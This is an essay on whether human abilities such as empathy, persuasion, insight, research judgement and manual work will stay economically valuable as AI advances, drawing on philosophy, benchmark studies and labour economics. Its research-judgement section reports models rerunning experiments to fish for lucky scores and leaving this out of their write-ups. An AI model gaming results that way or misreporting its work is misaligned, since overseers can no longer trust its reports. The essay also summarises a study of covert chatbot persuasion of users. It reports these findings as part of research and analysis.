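Harari's second step is sound for calculation. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the output a system gives for each input, the method it uses, and what it is physically made of. Two programs can sort a list by different methods, and each can run on different makers' computers, but the sorted list is the same. Turing made the same point with Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design that used wheels and cards. It could in principle have done what any electronic computer does, so electricity cannot be essential to computing.

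But Turing added a qualification, "considerations of speed apart". He estimated that the Analytical Engine would have been about 100 times slower than the computer at Manchester, which was itself one of the slower machines of 1950. Speed makes no difference in theory, but it does in most jobs, just as a correct decision to brake is useless if it comes ten seconds late.

Cost is missing too, as Korinek and Juelfs show when they state the idea formally. They write the economy's output as F(ℓ, m), where ℓ is human labour and m is machines and everything else. Machines can replace labour perfectly if, for any amount of labour and machines, there is some additional quantity of machines, Δm, such that

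F(0, m + Δm) ≥ F(ℓ, m)

Under this condition, enough extra machines could make up the loss if everybody stopped working. It sets no limit on how large Δm may be or what it may cost. Korinek and Juelfs cite an estimate that a computer could match the human brain with about 10^15 operations a second, given the right software. Fugaku, the leading supercomputer when they wrote, had passed 10^18, equal to about a thousand brains, and reportedly cost more than $1 billion. That is around $1 million a brain, not counting the software, which nobody had written. Computing has become cheaper since then, but a machine that can do a job may still cost more than the people who do it now, as Nissan's robots did in India.

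Harari's abacus example also covers only calculation. A sum comes out the same in wood or iron, but helping a frail man out of the bath depends on the strength, weight and softness of whatever holds him. McCay mentions that the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio objected to Harari's view that material is unimportant, and Campero and colleagues remark that a silicon copy of a person would breathe out sand. None of this shows that a robot could never bathe someone. Korinek and Juelfs add "sufficiently advanced sensors and actuators" (actuators are the parts that move) to their computing brain. Building those is a separate engineering problem, which Harari's second step does not help to solve.

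Harari's conclusion does not by itself justify his alarm, because having no reason to think that machines will *never* do something does not mean they will do it soon or cheaply. His urgency comes from examples. Facial recognition, he says, was until recently a favourite case of something babies could do and computers could not, and "for ever" has often meant a decade or two. For some abilities that was good evidence of speed, but people who named physical work in untidy places as a refuge have been right for much longer. A care aide with 30 years left to work could accept all three steps of Harari's argument and still retire before a machine can do the job.

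### A judge's reasons

Hodgson, who sat on the Court of Appeal of New South Wales, made the best principled case against Harari's view in *Rationality + Consciousness = Free Will* (2012), although he was not writing about jobs. McCay uses the book to ask whether consciousness might be worth money.

Hodgson thought that people reason in two ways. In formal reasoning, such as mathematics, the premises and rules force the conclusion, and computers can do this. In what he called plausible reasoning, the reasons support a conclusion without forcing it, often because they are of different kinds. For example, someone may have promised to help a friend when a person they find attractive invites them to dinner the same evening. Duty and desire have no common scale, so choosing between them takes judgement.

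His main example comes from his own work. A judge has to decide what happened between two people who tell different stories. The evidence includes letters from the time and sworn witnesses who contradict the letters and each other. One story fits the way people usually behave, and one witness seems honest but forgetful. No rule of formal reasoning determines how much weight a truthful manner should have against a letter. Yet judges reach decisions that are reasonable, though fallible.

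Hodgson's explanation was that a conscious person takes in all of this as a single whole, or gestalt, and responds to the whole. He argued that laws apply to classes of things, while each of these wholes is unique, so no law can determine the response. He also argued that evolution would not have favoured consciousness unless it did something useful. He pointed to quantum physics to make room for choices that the past does not determine, because on some interpretations it allows causes that only make their effects more likely.

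If this is right, machines that are not conscious cannot reason plausibly, or at least not as well as people, and much paid work depends on such reasoning. McCay gives the example of an architect, who has to weigh how a building looks against how it bears its load, and many jobs involve weighing ethical considerations against commercial ones. He suggests that even if machines came to dominate people, the machines might keep people on to do this weighing.

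McCay assumes that Hodgson's theory, or something like it, can survive its critics, and does not try to prove it. The critics he cites object to Hodgson's account of the laws of nature and to the role he gives evolution in producing consciousness. They doubt that a person controls a choice that nothing determines, since it may just be luck. They also doubt that free will of this kind could justify punishing people because they deserve it. McCay replies that many of these criticisms do not affect the economic argument. He is right about punishment, since a client can value a good judge without settling whether criminals deserve prison.

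The objection about laws of nature is harder to dismiss, because Hodgson's case for excluding machines relied on the claim that such laws are too general to cover a unique experience. The philosopher Justin Capes, one of the critics on McCay's list, asks why that should be so in his review, *Rationality + Consciousness = Free Will* (Capes, 2012). Every falling leaf takes its own path, yet the same laws of motion cover them all. Capes adds that a judge may see no decisive reason either way while unconscious processes in the brain determine the decision. Hodgson accepted that this was possible but thought it unlikely, because consciousness would then have no function. But evolution can preserve a trait that merely accompanies a useful one, so consciousness could have persisted without a function.

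The problem of luck also has an economic side. If nothing about the judge or the evidence settles the verdict, the same judge could hear the same case again and decide it the other way, and nobody would pay extra for that. Hodgson insisted that such choices fit the circumstances and are not random, but Capes does not think he answered the worry. If unpredictability were people's only advantage over machines, engineers could build it into machines. Turing described computers with a random element, which works like a die that the program throws.

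Turing had also answered an early version of Hodgson's main argument. He agreed that nobody can write rules of conduct for every situation. A driver may know to stop at red and go at green, and then meet a traffic light that shows both. But Turing thought that people who conclude from this that human beings cannot be machines confuse rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct are instructions that a person can be aware of and follow, while laws of behaviour are laws of nature that apply to a person's body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". Hodgson's judge has no complete set of rules of conduct, but the judge's brain may still follow laws of behaviour. Failing to find such laws would be little evidence that they don't exist. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anybody to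 predict its next reply from the earlier ones.

Programs that learn from examples are a practical case of this. McCay is right that they are still algorithms, since each step is arithmetic. But they weigh evidence without being given a rule for ranking one kind against another. So an algorithm can weigh evidence without the kind of rule that Hodgson's judge lacks. People can test whether it does this well.

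McCay limits his claim in two ways. It applies only while AI is not conscious. And readers who doubt that plausible reasoning is impossible for machines may still accept the weaker claim that it is very difficult for them. That claim is easier to defend, but it makes the refuge temporary, because the difficulty would only delay the worst effects on workers.

### What machines will "never" do

Turing listed other things that people said a machine would never do, including being kind, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, falling in love, and enjoying strawberries and cream. He noticed that people seldom gave any reason for these claims, and he suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and good for one narrow purpose. He compared these people to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn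 French.

Ada Lovelace supported one item on the list, doing something really new, when she wrote in 1842 that Babbage's engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that machines often took him by surprise. He also expected that engineers would one day teach machines instead of writing out every instruction, and that the teacher would then be largely ignorant of what was going on inside. This fairly describes how companies build AI systems now.

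The same warning applies to predictions that machines will acquire every ability because they have acquired so many. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view.

One argument for a permanent limit rests on mathematical logic rather than on what past machines could do. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel studied formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules for proving statements. He showed how to build, for any consistent system that contains enough arithmetic, a sentence that amounts to "I am not provable in this system". If the system proved this sentence, the sentence would be false. A system that proves only true statements therefore cannot prove it, which means that the sentence is true. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that any machine that proves theorems corresponds to a formal system, so there is a truth that it cannot prove but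 that a person can see. If an engineer adds that truth to the machine, the new machine has its own unprovable sentence. The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989 and 1994, and added that consciousness must come from quantum processes in the brain.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* sets out the standard replies. A person can see that a system's Gödel sentence is true only by knowing that the system is consistent. If human minds are formal systems, Gödel's second theorem implies that they cannot prove their own consistency, and they may not be consistent. Lucas answered that people's inconsistencies are mistakes, which they correct when they notice them. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf objected that the system behind human reasoning might be too complicated for anyone to write out its Gödel sentence. C. H. Whiteley offered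 the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula", which other people can see is true but Lucas cannot assert without contradicting himself, so humans seem to have similar limits.

Penrose's later version depends on mathematicians knowing that their own reasoning is sound. His critics point to Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, which contained an error that went unnoticed until 1890. Gödel himself concluded only that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that nobody can ever solve. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, likewise concludes that the theorems alone do not show that the mind is more than a machine. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) questions whether a system is unable to prove its own consistency. On this account, the statement that Gödel showed a system cannot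 prove is stronger than consistency requires, and ordinary arithmetic can verify its own consistency in the weaker sense.

Even if Lucas was right, his argument would protect very few jobs. He claimed only that the mind is "one respect better" than any given machine because it can see the truth of a specially built sentence, an ability no employer pays for.

### If consciousness changes results

In 1949 a professor named Jefferson declared that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing answered that nobody can check for such feelings even in other people. We talk to them, and if their answers are good enough we politely assume that they think. Jefferson required feeling as well as a good sonnet, and a labour market may or may not reward the feeling.

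One way consciousness could affect a worker's value is by changing the results of the work, in which case tests should show it. Researchers could collect old court cases in which a confession or DNA later settled the facts, give judges and machines the evidence as it stood at the trial, and compare how often each was right. If judges kept doing better while machines improved at everything else, Hodgson's theory would gain support, although experience of life might explain the result equally well. If the machines did as well as the judges, consciousness would have given the judges no advantage in accuracy.

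If consciousness does not change the results of work, it can matter economically only to buyers who value it for itself, such as a patient who wants to be understood by someone who can also suffer. Even perfect performance by a machine would not remove that preference.

Some decisions, such as how long a prison sentence should be, cannot be checked against later evidence. People can still compare decisions made by humans and machines, and the reasons given for them, without knowing who made which. If they cannot tell the machine's decisions from the human ones, the remaining objection, which may be a good one, is to a machine making the decision at all rather than to its ability.

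Campero and colleagues sort 14 well-known doubts about machine consciousness, without taking sides. Three hold that digital systems cannot produce the right outputs, for example because consciousness requires solving problems that no computer can solve. The other 11 concern how the outputs are produced or the physical material involved, such as the electromagnetic fields in a brain or the organisation of living cells. Even if one of these 11 is correct, a machine that felt nothing could still take a person's job.

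Perhaps a machine would have to be conscious to match people at some tasks. In that case Harari would be wrong that intelligence and consciousness are separating. As McCay notes, Harari already believes that algorithms made of flesh are conscious, so he should perhaps take conscious machines more seriously. But this requirement would not protect workers, because a conscious machine could do the job too.

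### Wanting the line to exist

People often decide that an ability was never real intelligence once a machine has it, which AI researchers call the AI effect. Chess was considered a mark of intelligence until Deep Blue won, and then critics said the computer had merely used brute force. The change of mind is sometimes reasonable, since Deep Blue showed that a machine could play superb chess without being able to do much else. But redefining intelligence doesn't protect a job if the employer is paying for the result.

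The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin used the same name for a related effect, which they tested in five studies with 5,111 people. In the first, they sorted human attributes into those that people thought AI shared, such as logic, memory and language, and those they thought were distinctively human, such as humour, beliefs and having a personality. In the second, participants who read an article about advances in AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential to being human than did participants who read one about trees. Two more studies examined other explanations, including that participants were only giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In the last, merely mentioning advances in AI produced the effect.

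In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin write that participants raised their ratings of the qualities AI seemed to lack, but rated logic and language as no less essential than before. They add that the participants took part before ChatGPT became widely known, so people who now use such systems every day might respond differently.

Turing wrote that people like to believe humanity is superior to the rest of creation, and would prefer it to be "necessarily superior" because then it could not lose its position. He called this the "heads in the sand" objection, and thought consolation was a more fitting response than refutation.

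But a motive for believing something does not make it false. This applies both to people who want some abilities to be safe from machines and to the heads of AI companies, who have a motive to believe that machines will soon do everything. A motive does weaken popular conviction as evidence. If people would feel sure that some abilities are safe whether or not they are, we learn very little from how many feel sure. Santoro and Monin also asked what makes someone human, which is a different question from what machines can do. Someone could be right that humour is essential to being human even if a machine wrote better jokes.

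## How machines now score on the abilities most often called human

Researchers have now tested AI systems against people on most of the abilities that workers hope will protect them, including empathy, persuasion and judgement. Some tests are stronger evidence than others. A system that outperforms randomly chosen volunteers may still do worse than professionals, whose wages are at stake. Answering a test question is also easier than delivering finished work that a client will pay for. All of these tests measure absolute advantage, so they cannot show what a task would still pay a person once machines can do it.

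### Empathy and care

Doctors and nurses are a demanding comparison for a chatbot on empathy, since patients hope they will be kind. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* reviews 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared the empathy of chatbots and healthcare professionals. The chatbots scored higher in 13 of them, and the two exceptions both concerned dermatology. Thirteen of the 15 studies, all using ChatGPT-3.5 or GPT-4, gave enough data to combine. On average, the chatbots led by 0.87 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary), or about two points on a ten-point scale. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average chatbot reply scored higher than about four in five of the professionals' replies.

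Another review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, combines four studies that compared physicians' own replies with AI-assisted ones. The AI-assisted replies scored 1.02 standard deviations higher on average. Results varied considerably between the studies, and about 73 per cent of that variation reflects real differences rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to what any one clinic would see.

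ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, so these results probably understate how caring a current chatbot can sound. In other ways the results favor the machines, because the raters were stand-ins for patients and judged only text, so tone of voice, pauses and touch didn't count. High ratings therefore show that a reply looks caring on the page, but not that a frightened patient felt better or took the medicine.

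Ratings of a reply also depend on whether readers know who wrote it. A blind rating measures the words, but once readers know the source, their ratings also reflect what they think of machines. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, designed an experiment to separate the effect of the words from the effect of the label, using answers that chatbots and physicians had given to patients' questions on an online forum. They varied who had written an answer independently of who readers believed had written it, so a physician's answer could appear as a chatbot's or the reverse. A hospital that tells patients when a chatbot is writing to them needs to know both effects, and a pooled empathy score does not show them separately.

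These studies cover only a small part of a home care aide's work. The aide writes messages to clients' families, and a chatbot could probably write them at least as warmly. But noticing that a client is more confused than he was last week requires being there and having seen him then.

### Persuasion

In 2013, Frey and Osborne listed persuasion among the social skills that protected jobs. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on persuasion, with 18,978 conversations in total. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated the proposal again. A control group discussed a neutral topic with an AI.

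The AI systems moved opinion by about 12.9 points more than a control chat did. The researchers compared them with increasingly strong human opponents, all of whom had smaller effects. People picked at random online moved opinion by 4.7 points, and the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 such people moved it by 7.2. Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations, moved it by 6.9. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved it by 8.3, even though they had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

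Forty-three of the debaters then trained for two four-hour sessions against the AI that had beaten them. They could see what it would have said at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their improvement, to 9.7 points, was small enough that it could have been chance. In the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

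The AI was more persuasive mainly because it wrote more. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI sent 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached champions fell to zero. The number of checkable claims it made in a conversation also fell, from about 37 to about 12, and across all the groups, human and machine, the number of such claims closely predicted persuasion. The champions' equal performance under these limits gives professional persuaders little economic protection, because employers have no reason to slow the AI down.

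People who talked to the slowed-down AI felt less understood, by 6.8 points on a 100-point scale, than people who talked to the fast one, although the slower one seemed more human to them. Part of what readers in the empathy studies scored as empathy in a chatbot may therefore be the length and detail of its replies, which a busy doctor can't match.

In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for that charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. Donations are a closer measure of real work than opinion scores, though the canvassers were at a disadvantage because they had to type.

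Hackenburg and colleagues asked people to re-rate a policy five to ten months after their conversation. Among those who did, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the conversations. The persuaders and listeners were strangers, and the team notes that messages between people who know each other, such as a doctor and a patient, can be unusually effective. The findings therefore don't challenge the part of social skill that Frey and Osborne still thought safe in 2023, meeting in person and long-standing relationships. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which telling people that a message came from AI did not make it less persuasive.

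The listeners could hardly tell true claims from false ones, and the false claims persuaded them about as well as the true ones did. A charity or bank that would be held responsible for a false statement therefore still needs somebody to check what the machine tells people.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion on people who, unlike the participants in these experiments, had not agreed to sit through a conversation. They built their own chatbot service and paid 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it for everyday purposes. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, when the subject came up naturally, at most once per relevant conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a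 single conversation with a bot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. The share of people who would vote for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point after the covert argument, which is indistinguishable from zero, and by 21 points after the open conversation. The main obstacle to the covert argument was getting the subject raised. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the service, but 40 per cent still never saw it mentioned.

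Velez and colleagues did not compare machines with human persuaders, so their result does not show that people would do better. It does help separate a street fundraiser's two tasks, stopping a passerby and then making the case. Machines have become very good at making the case in text, but neither study tested how well they get a stranger to stop.

### Creativity and insight

Solving a mathematical problem that has defeated every expert is among the hardest tests of insight. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of papers produced by one of its models. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 372 results from about 4,000 open problems that OpenAI gave the model. It solved 63 per cent of the 372 in full and special cases of another 27 per cent. Ninety were on a list of the 500 most important open problems, as ranked by AI systems. Each result took about three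 hours of ordinary computing on average, and Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at between $100 and $1,000 per result.

OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues call normal at the frontier of mathematics. For 42 per cent of the results, the company supplied a complete proof that a computer program had checked line by line.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined.

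The figures do not support playing down these results by saying that machines are good only at finding counterexamples. A counterexample is a single case that disproves a general claim, and machines can try a great many cases. But only 21 per cent of OpenAI's results were counterexamples. In djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

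People who know the field are the ones to judge whether the work is creative. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects what mathematicians wrote in the days after the October release. One of them, Roman Sauer, called OpenAI's solutions to two problems "deeply creative". His favourite trick, replacing a geometric space with a certain object from another branch of mathematics, appeared in the solutions. So did a paper in which he and a colleague had used the trick, and another mathematician's extension of that paper. In his view, the two problems could not be further apart.

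Frey and Osborne's revised distinction does not fit this case well. In 2023 they accepted that machines can recombine existing ideas but still reserved conceptual leaps for people. By that standard the two solutions are recombination, since the trick was already in print. But Sauer repeats the saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply repeatedly with skill. If experts make most of their discoveries this way, the ability to make conceptual leaps would protect very few mathematicians.

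Mathematics also suits machines unusually well because a proof is either right or wrong, and a program can often check it. Novels and logos can't be checked this way, so these results are weaker evidence about work that depends on taste. Mathematicians had also chosen the problems, and answering a question people already think worth asking is a different skill from finding one nobody has thought of.

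### Judgement in research

Scientists use the term "research taste" for the ability to choose the right question and experiment, and many of them regard it as the last thing a machine would learn. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this ability on eight unpublished problems in AI research. The model under test described an experiment in words, a separate AI system ran it, and the model read the report and decided what to try next. The model wrote no code, and the separate system stayed the same throughout. The model had 40 hours of computing on one chip.

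For comparison they recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two of them attempted each problem under the same limits and without AI help in designing experiments, and only the best attempt counted. The score is the computing time the expert needed to reach some level of performance divided by the time the model needed, so a model that took 20 hours to match an expert's 40 would score 2. Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's best model in the test, scored 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert.

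The best models' scores on this measure have doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final result, ignoring how much computing it took, doubles only about every 15 months.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published the same month, Owen and Bye (2026) found much weaker performance. They asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method better than a strong existing one, and gave each 3,000 hours of computing. They compared the results with a human-designed method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. In that method, an AI system learns from its own earlier mistakes. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain once they allowed for how much it slowed training, and it seems to have copied older techniques. Newer models that had probably seen the paper did better but did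 not match the human method.

The two results are compatible because the tests differ in what they ask for and whom they compare the models with. TasteVal supplied the problem and a quick, reliable score to aim at. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of the problems, the result for an earlier model, Opus 5.0, dropped from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop could be chance. Owen and Bye compared the models with a successful published paper. Most research projects do not produce a paper that good, so a model that falls far short of it may not fall far short of a typical researcher with the same budget. Neither of their two main models was as recent as Opus 5.5.

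Invention also separates people from machines less clearly than one might expect. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system sort 540 of the models' final submissions by how new they were. Most of the better ones combined published techniques, some altered a technique, and none contained a component that wasn't already in the literature. The human experts, who were limited to 40 hours, also combined existing techniques, and none of their submissions contained a new component either.

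People did show an advantage in judging whether a result means anything. Training the same system twice gives slightly different scores, so a small gain may be luck. The strongest human researchers measured this variation in their first experiment and ignored any later gain smaller than it, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. Owen and Bye saw a worse version of this fault in both of their models, which reran nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all.

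An AI assistant saves a researcher less time than its speed suggests if the researcher has to check every claim it makes. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argues that most tests of AI research cover only work that is easy to verify. In its two case studies, agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, and the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results.

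### Whole projects

Most paid work takes longer than one conversation, and clients usually pay for a finished job or not at all. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects that professionals had already completed for pay, and counted how often the agent's work was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Anthropic's page on Claude Fable 5.2, a model it released in November 2026, reports 41.3 per cent.

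The same page gives 17.9 per cent for the previous version, Fable 5.1. That model did far better on other tests, scoring 83.5 per cent on one that involved operating a computer. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models work that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards they apply to people. Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 65 per cent on average. When one of Epoch's researchers had earlier tried to hand over his own job to AI, it failed every task.

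The scores come from different tasks, so they are not strictly comparable, but they probably differ so much mainly because of how the work is marked. Epoch gives 65 per cent to a report that meets about two-thirds of the criteria. The Remote Labor Index would count the same report as a failure if the professional's version was better.

Small faults add up quickly. Suppose every project has ten parts, the agent gets each part right independently, and one bad part ruins the whole. An agent that gets 69 per cent of parts right completes about 2.5 per cent of projects, and one that gets 92 per cent right completes about 43 per cent. Real projects are less regular, but the example helps explain how an agent can look capable for years while delivering almost nothing a client would accept, and then improve sharply within 13 months. The remaining gap may close quickly for the same reason.

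Even Fable 5.2 fell short of the professional on nearly three in five projects. A client cannot tell beforehand which projects will fall short, and the research tests show that an agent's own account of its work is not always reliable. So for now, someone who knows what good work looks like has to check it. This part of the freelancer's job is safer than the rest, although one reviewer can probably check the output of several agents.

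The clerk described at the start does simpler work than most freelancers. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows in Anthropic's table, the best model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 53.9 per cent and Fable 5.2 scored 51.4. At those scores, neither model could run an office unattended, but an employer can still cut the number of clerks by having software do half the work.

### Work with the hands

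The Remote Labor Index leaves out jobs that must be done in person, so it doesn't cover aides, plumbers or bricklayers. The best recent figure for robotics in the same table comes from a simulation. On the RoboDojo Sim benchmark, which Anthropic ran itself, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent, compared with 39.4 for Opus 5.5, 29.8 for GPT-6 Astra and 27.6 for Fable 5.1.

The improvement suggests that the general models behind chatbots are also learning to work out what a robot should do next, an ability Moravec would have expected to come late. But in a simulation, a cup that falls can be put back without harm, and the designers decide in advance how slippery it is. A robot bathing a man in a real bathroom has to cope with a wet floor and with him flinching when the water is cold, and it must not drop him even once. Frey and Osborne stressed this danger in 2023, and a simulation does not test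 it.

It is therefore hard to say how many years robots trail software, and a percentage from a simulation doesn't measure the same thing as a percentage of finished projects. The kinds of evidence can still be compared. In experiments on written persuasion, machines beat world champions and raised real money. For freelance computer work, there is a count of finished jobs. For bathing a frail person, the 64.9 per cent is evidence about only one requirement, and the hands, the sensors and the safety record are separate problems.

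For each ability, the table lists the best machine result and the part of the work where people still have an advantage or where machines have not been tested.

| Ability | Best current result | Where people keep an advantage, or tests have not reached |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | Chatbots' written replies scored 0.87 standard deviations above health professionals' | Face-to-face care, touch, noticing a change in someone |
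| Persuasion | AI moved opinion by 12.9 points, elite debaters by 8.3 | Starting the conversation, long-standing relationships |
| Insight | 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics resolved in six months | Choosing new questions, work judged by taste |
| Research judgement | Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts | Telling a real gain from luck, reporting it honestly |
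| Whole remote projects | Fable 5.2 matched or beat professionals on 41.3 per cent | Reliable delivery without somebody checking |
| Manual work | Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent in a robot simulation | Physical work in homes and other untidy places |

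## Whether people could still earn a living if machines did every task better

If the remaining gaps closed and machines could write, persuade, prove theorems and bathe frail people better than anyone, people would have no absolute advantage in any task. They could still have work, because as long as machine time is scarce, it pays to use machines where they are furthest ahead and leave the rest to people. This does not establish how much that work would pay.

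### Leaving people the work where they lag least

Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or give 10 haircuts in an hour, while a person can write one report or give half a haircut. The machine is 100 times as fast at reports but only 20 times as fast at haircuts. In the time each takes to give one haircut, the machine could write ten reports and the person could write two. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in haircuts.

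The machine's rental price determines the wage. A report from the machine costs $4 and a haircut costs $40. A person who does half a haircut an hour saves a salon $20 of machine time, so the salon can afford to pay up to $20 an hour. The same person writes one report an hour, and nobody would pay more than $4 for it, so the person cuts hair. Over 2,000 hours a year, $20 an hour comes to $40,000, a little more than the median home care aide earned in 2025.

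Suppose engineers then make the machine ten times faster at haircuts but no faster at reports. A machine haircut now costs $4, so the half a haircut a person can do in an hour is worth $2. The person earns more by writing reports for $4 an hour, or $8,000 a year. The person cuts hair as well as before but now has a comparative advantage in reports, because a haircut takes the person as long as two reports and the machine only as long as one. Comparative advantage shows which task a person should do, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum level of pay. It already applies today, when about a billion people in Africa cannot afford a healthy diet.

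Lower pay in dollars does not always make people poorer, because prices may fall even more. Suppose hourly pay falls to a fifth of its old level and the price of a machine haircut falls to a tenth. An hour's work that used to buy half a haircut now buys a whole one. But if rent stays the same, a tenant has to work five times as many hours to pay it. The outcome depends on whether machines also make necessities cheaper.

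The wage also depends on machines staying scarce. The rental is $400 because people have more uses for the machines than there are machine-hours available. If manufacturers built so many that the rental fell to $40, a barber's hour would save only $2 of machine time, even at the original speeds.

Susskind counts comparative advantage among the limits on automation that would remain even if machines did everything better. Once wages and rental prices have adjusted, machines do not take every task they could do. He gives the example of the footballer Lionel Messi, who would be foolish to give up football for knitting even if he were the world's fastest knitter. The example depends on there being only one Messi. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) note in *Organizing Intelligence* that human expertise is in fixed supply, which lets experts charge extra for it, whereas anybody can copy an AI system's expertise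 for the cost of the compute that runs the copy. If a club could copy Messi cheaply, one copy would play football and another would knit. Other people would then get knitting work only because of the cost of compute.

### An economy of labour and compute

Pascual Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, works out in *We Won't be Missed* where this leads if compute keeps growing. His model starts from a list of every kind of useful work. People can do each kind, and so can computers:

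X = L + Q/α

X is the amount of one kind of work done, L is the human labour spent on it, and Q is the compute spent on it. α is the compute needed to replicate one unit of human work, and it differs from task to task. In the haircut example, with compute measured in machine-hours, α is one-twentieth for an hour of human barbering and one-hundredth for an hour of human report writing. The economy's total output depends on the amounts of all kinds of work, and doubling every amount doubles output.

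Restrepo assumes that the world develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to turn compute into every kind of useful work. Every α therefore eventually settles at a finite value. He also assumes that the total stock of compute grows without limit. AGI makes it possible to automate everything, but not necessarily worthwhile, because compute used for one task is not available for another.

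He then divides work into two kinds. Work is a bottleneck if output cannot grow without limit unless the amount of that work or the value of an extra unit of it does too. He lists growing food, producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science as likely examples. Work is supplementary if output can grow without limit while both the amount of that work and the value of an extra unit stay bounded. His suggested examples are arts and crafts, hospitality, design, customer support, judging court cases and possibly academic economics. These examples are only illustrations, because which work is a bottleneck depends on what people in the future want.

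His main result is that machines eventually take on all bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Suppose machines did half of the bottleneck tasks and people did the other half. As compute grew, machines would produce more, while people's output would stay about the same because the number of workers is fixed. An extra unit of people's work would become more and more valuable until it was worth more than the finite amount of compute needed to replicate it, and producers would then move compute into those tasks. The value of supplementary work stays bounded and may never reach that of the compute needed to automate it, so people may keep some of this work entirely to themselves.

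This seems to contradict the economist David Ricardo's theory of trade, the source of the idea of comparative advantage. If AI is like a foreign country full of geniuses, the theory seems to imply that each side should specialise and trade. Restrepo replies that it does not imply that both sides specialise completely. In Ricardo's example of two countries and two goods, at least one country specialises. When one country is much larger than the other, it makes both goods, and its costs set their relative prices.

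Suppose a city wants 10,000 haircuts a day and 1,000 people work eight hours each as barbers. At two hours a haircut, they give 4,000, and machines have to supply the other 6,000 as well as write the reports, so only the people specialise. Because some customers pay $40 for a machine haircut, human barbers can charge the same and earn $20 an hour. If there were 3,000 barbers, they could give all the haircuts the city wanted, and competition among them could push their pay below $20 an hour.

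### What people would earn

Once machines do some of every bottleneck task, a person's contribution is worth the compute it frees for other uses. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, Restrepo shows that total output becomes

Y = A × (Q + the sum of α × L over all tasks)

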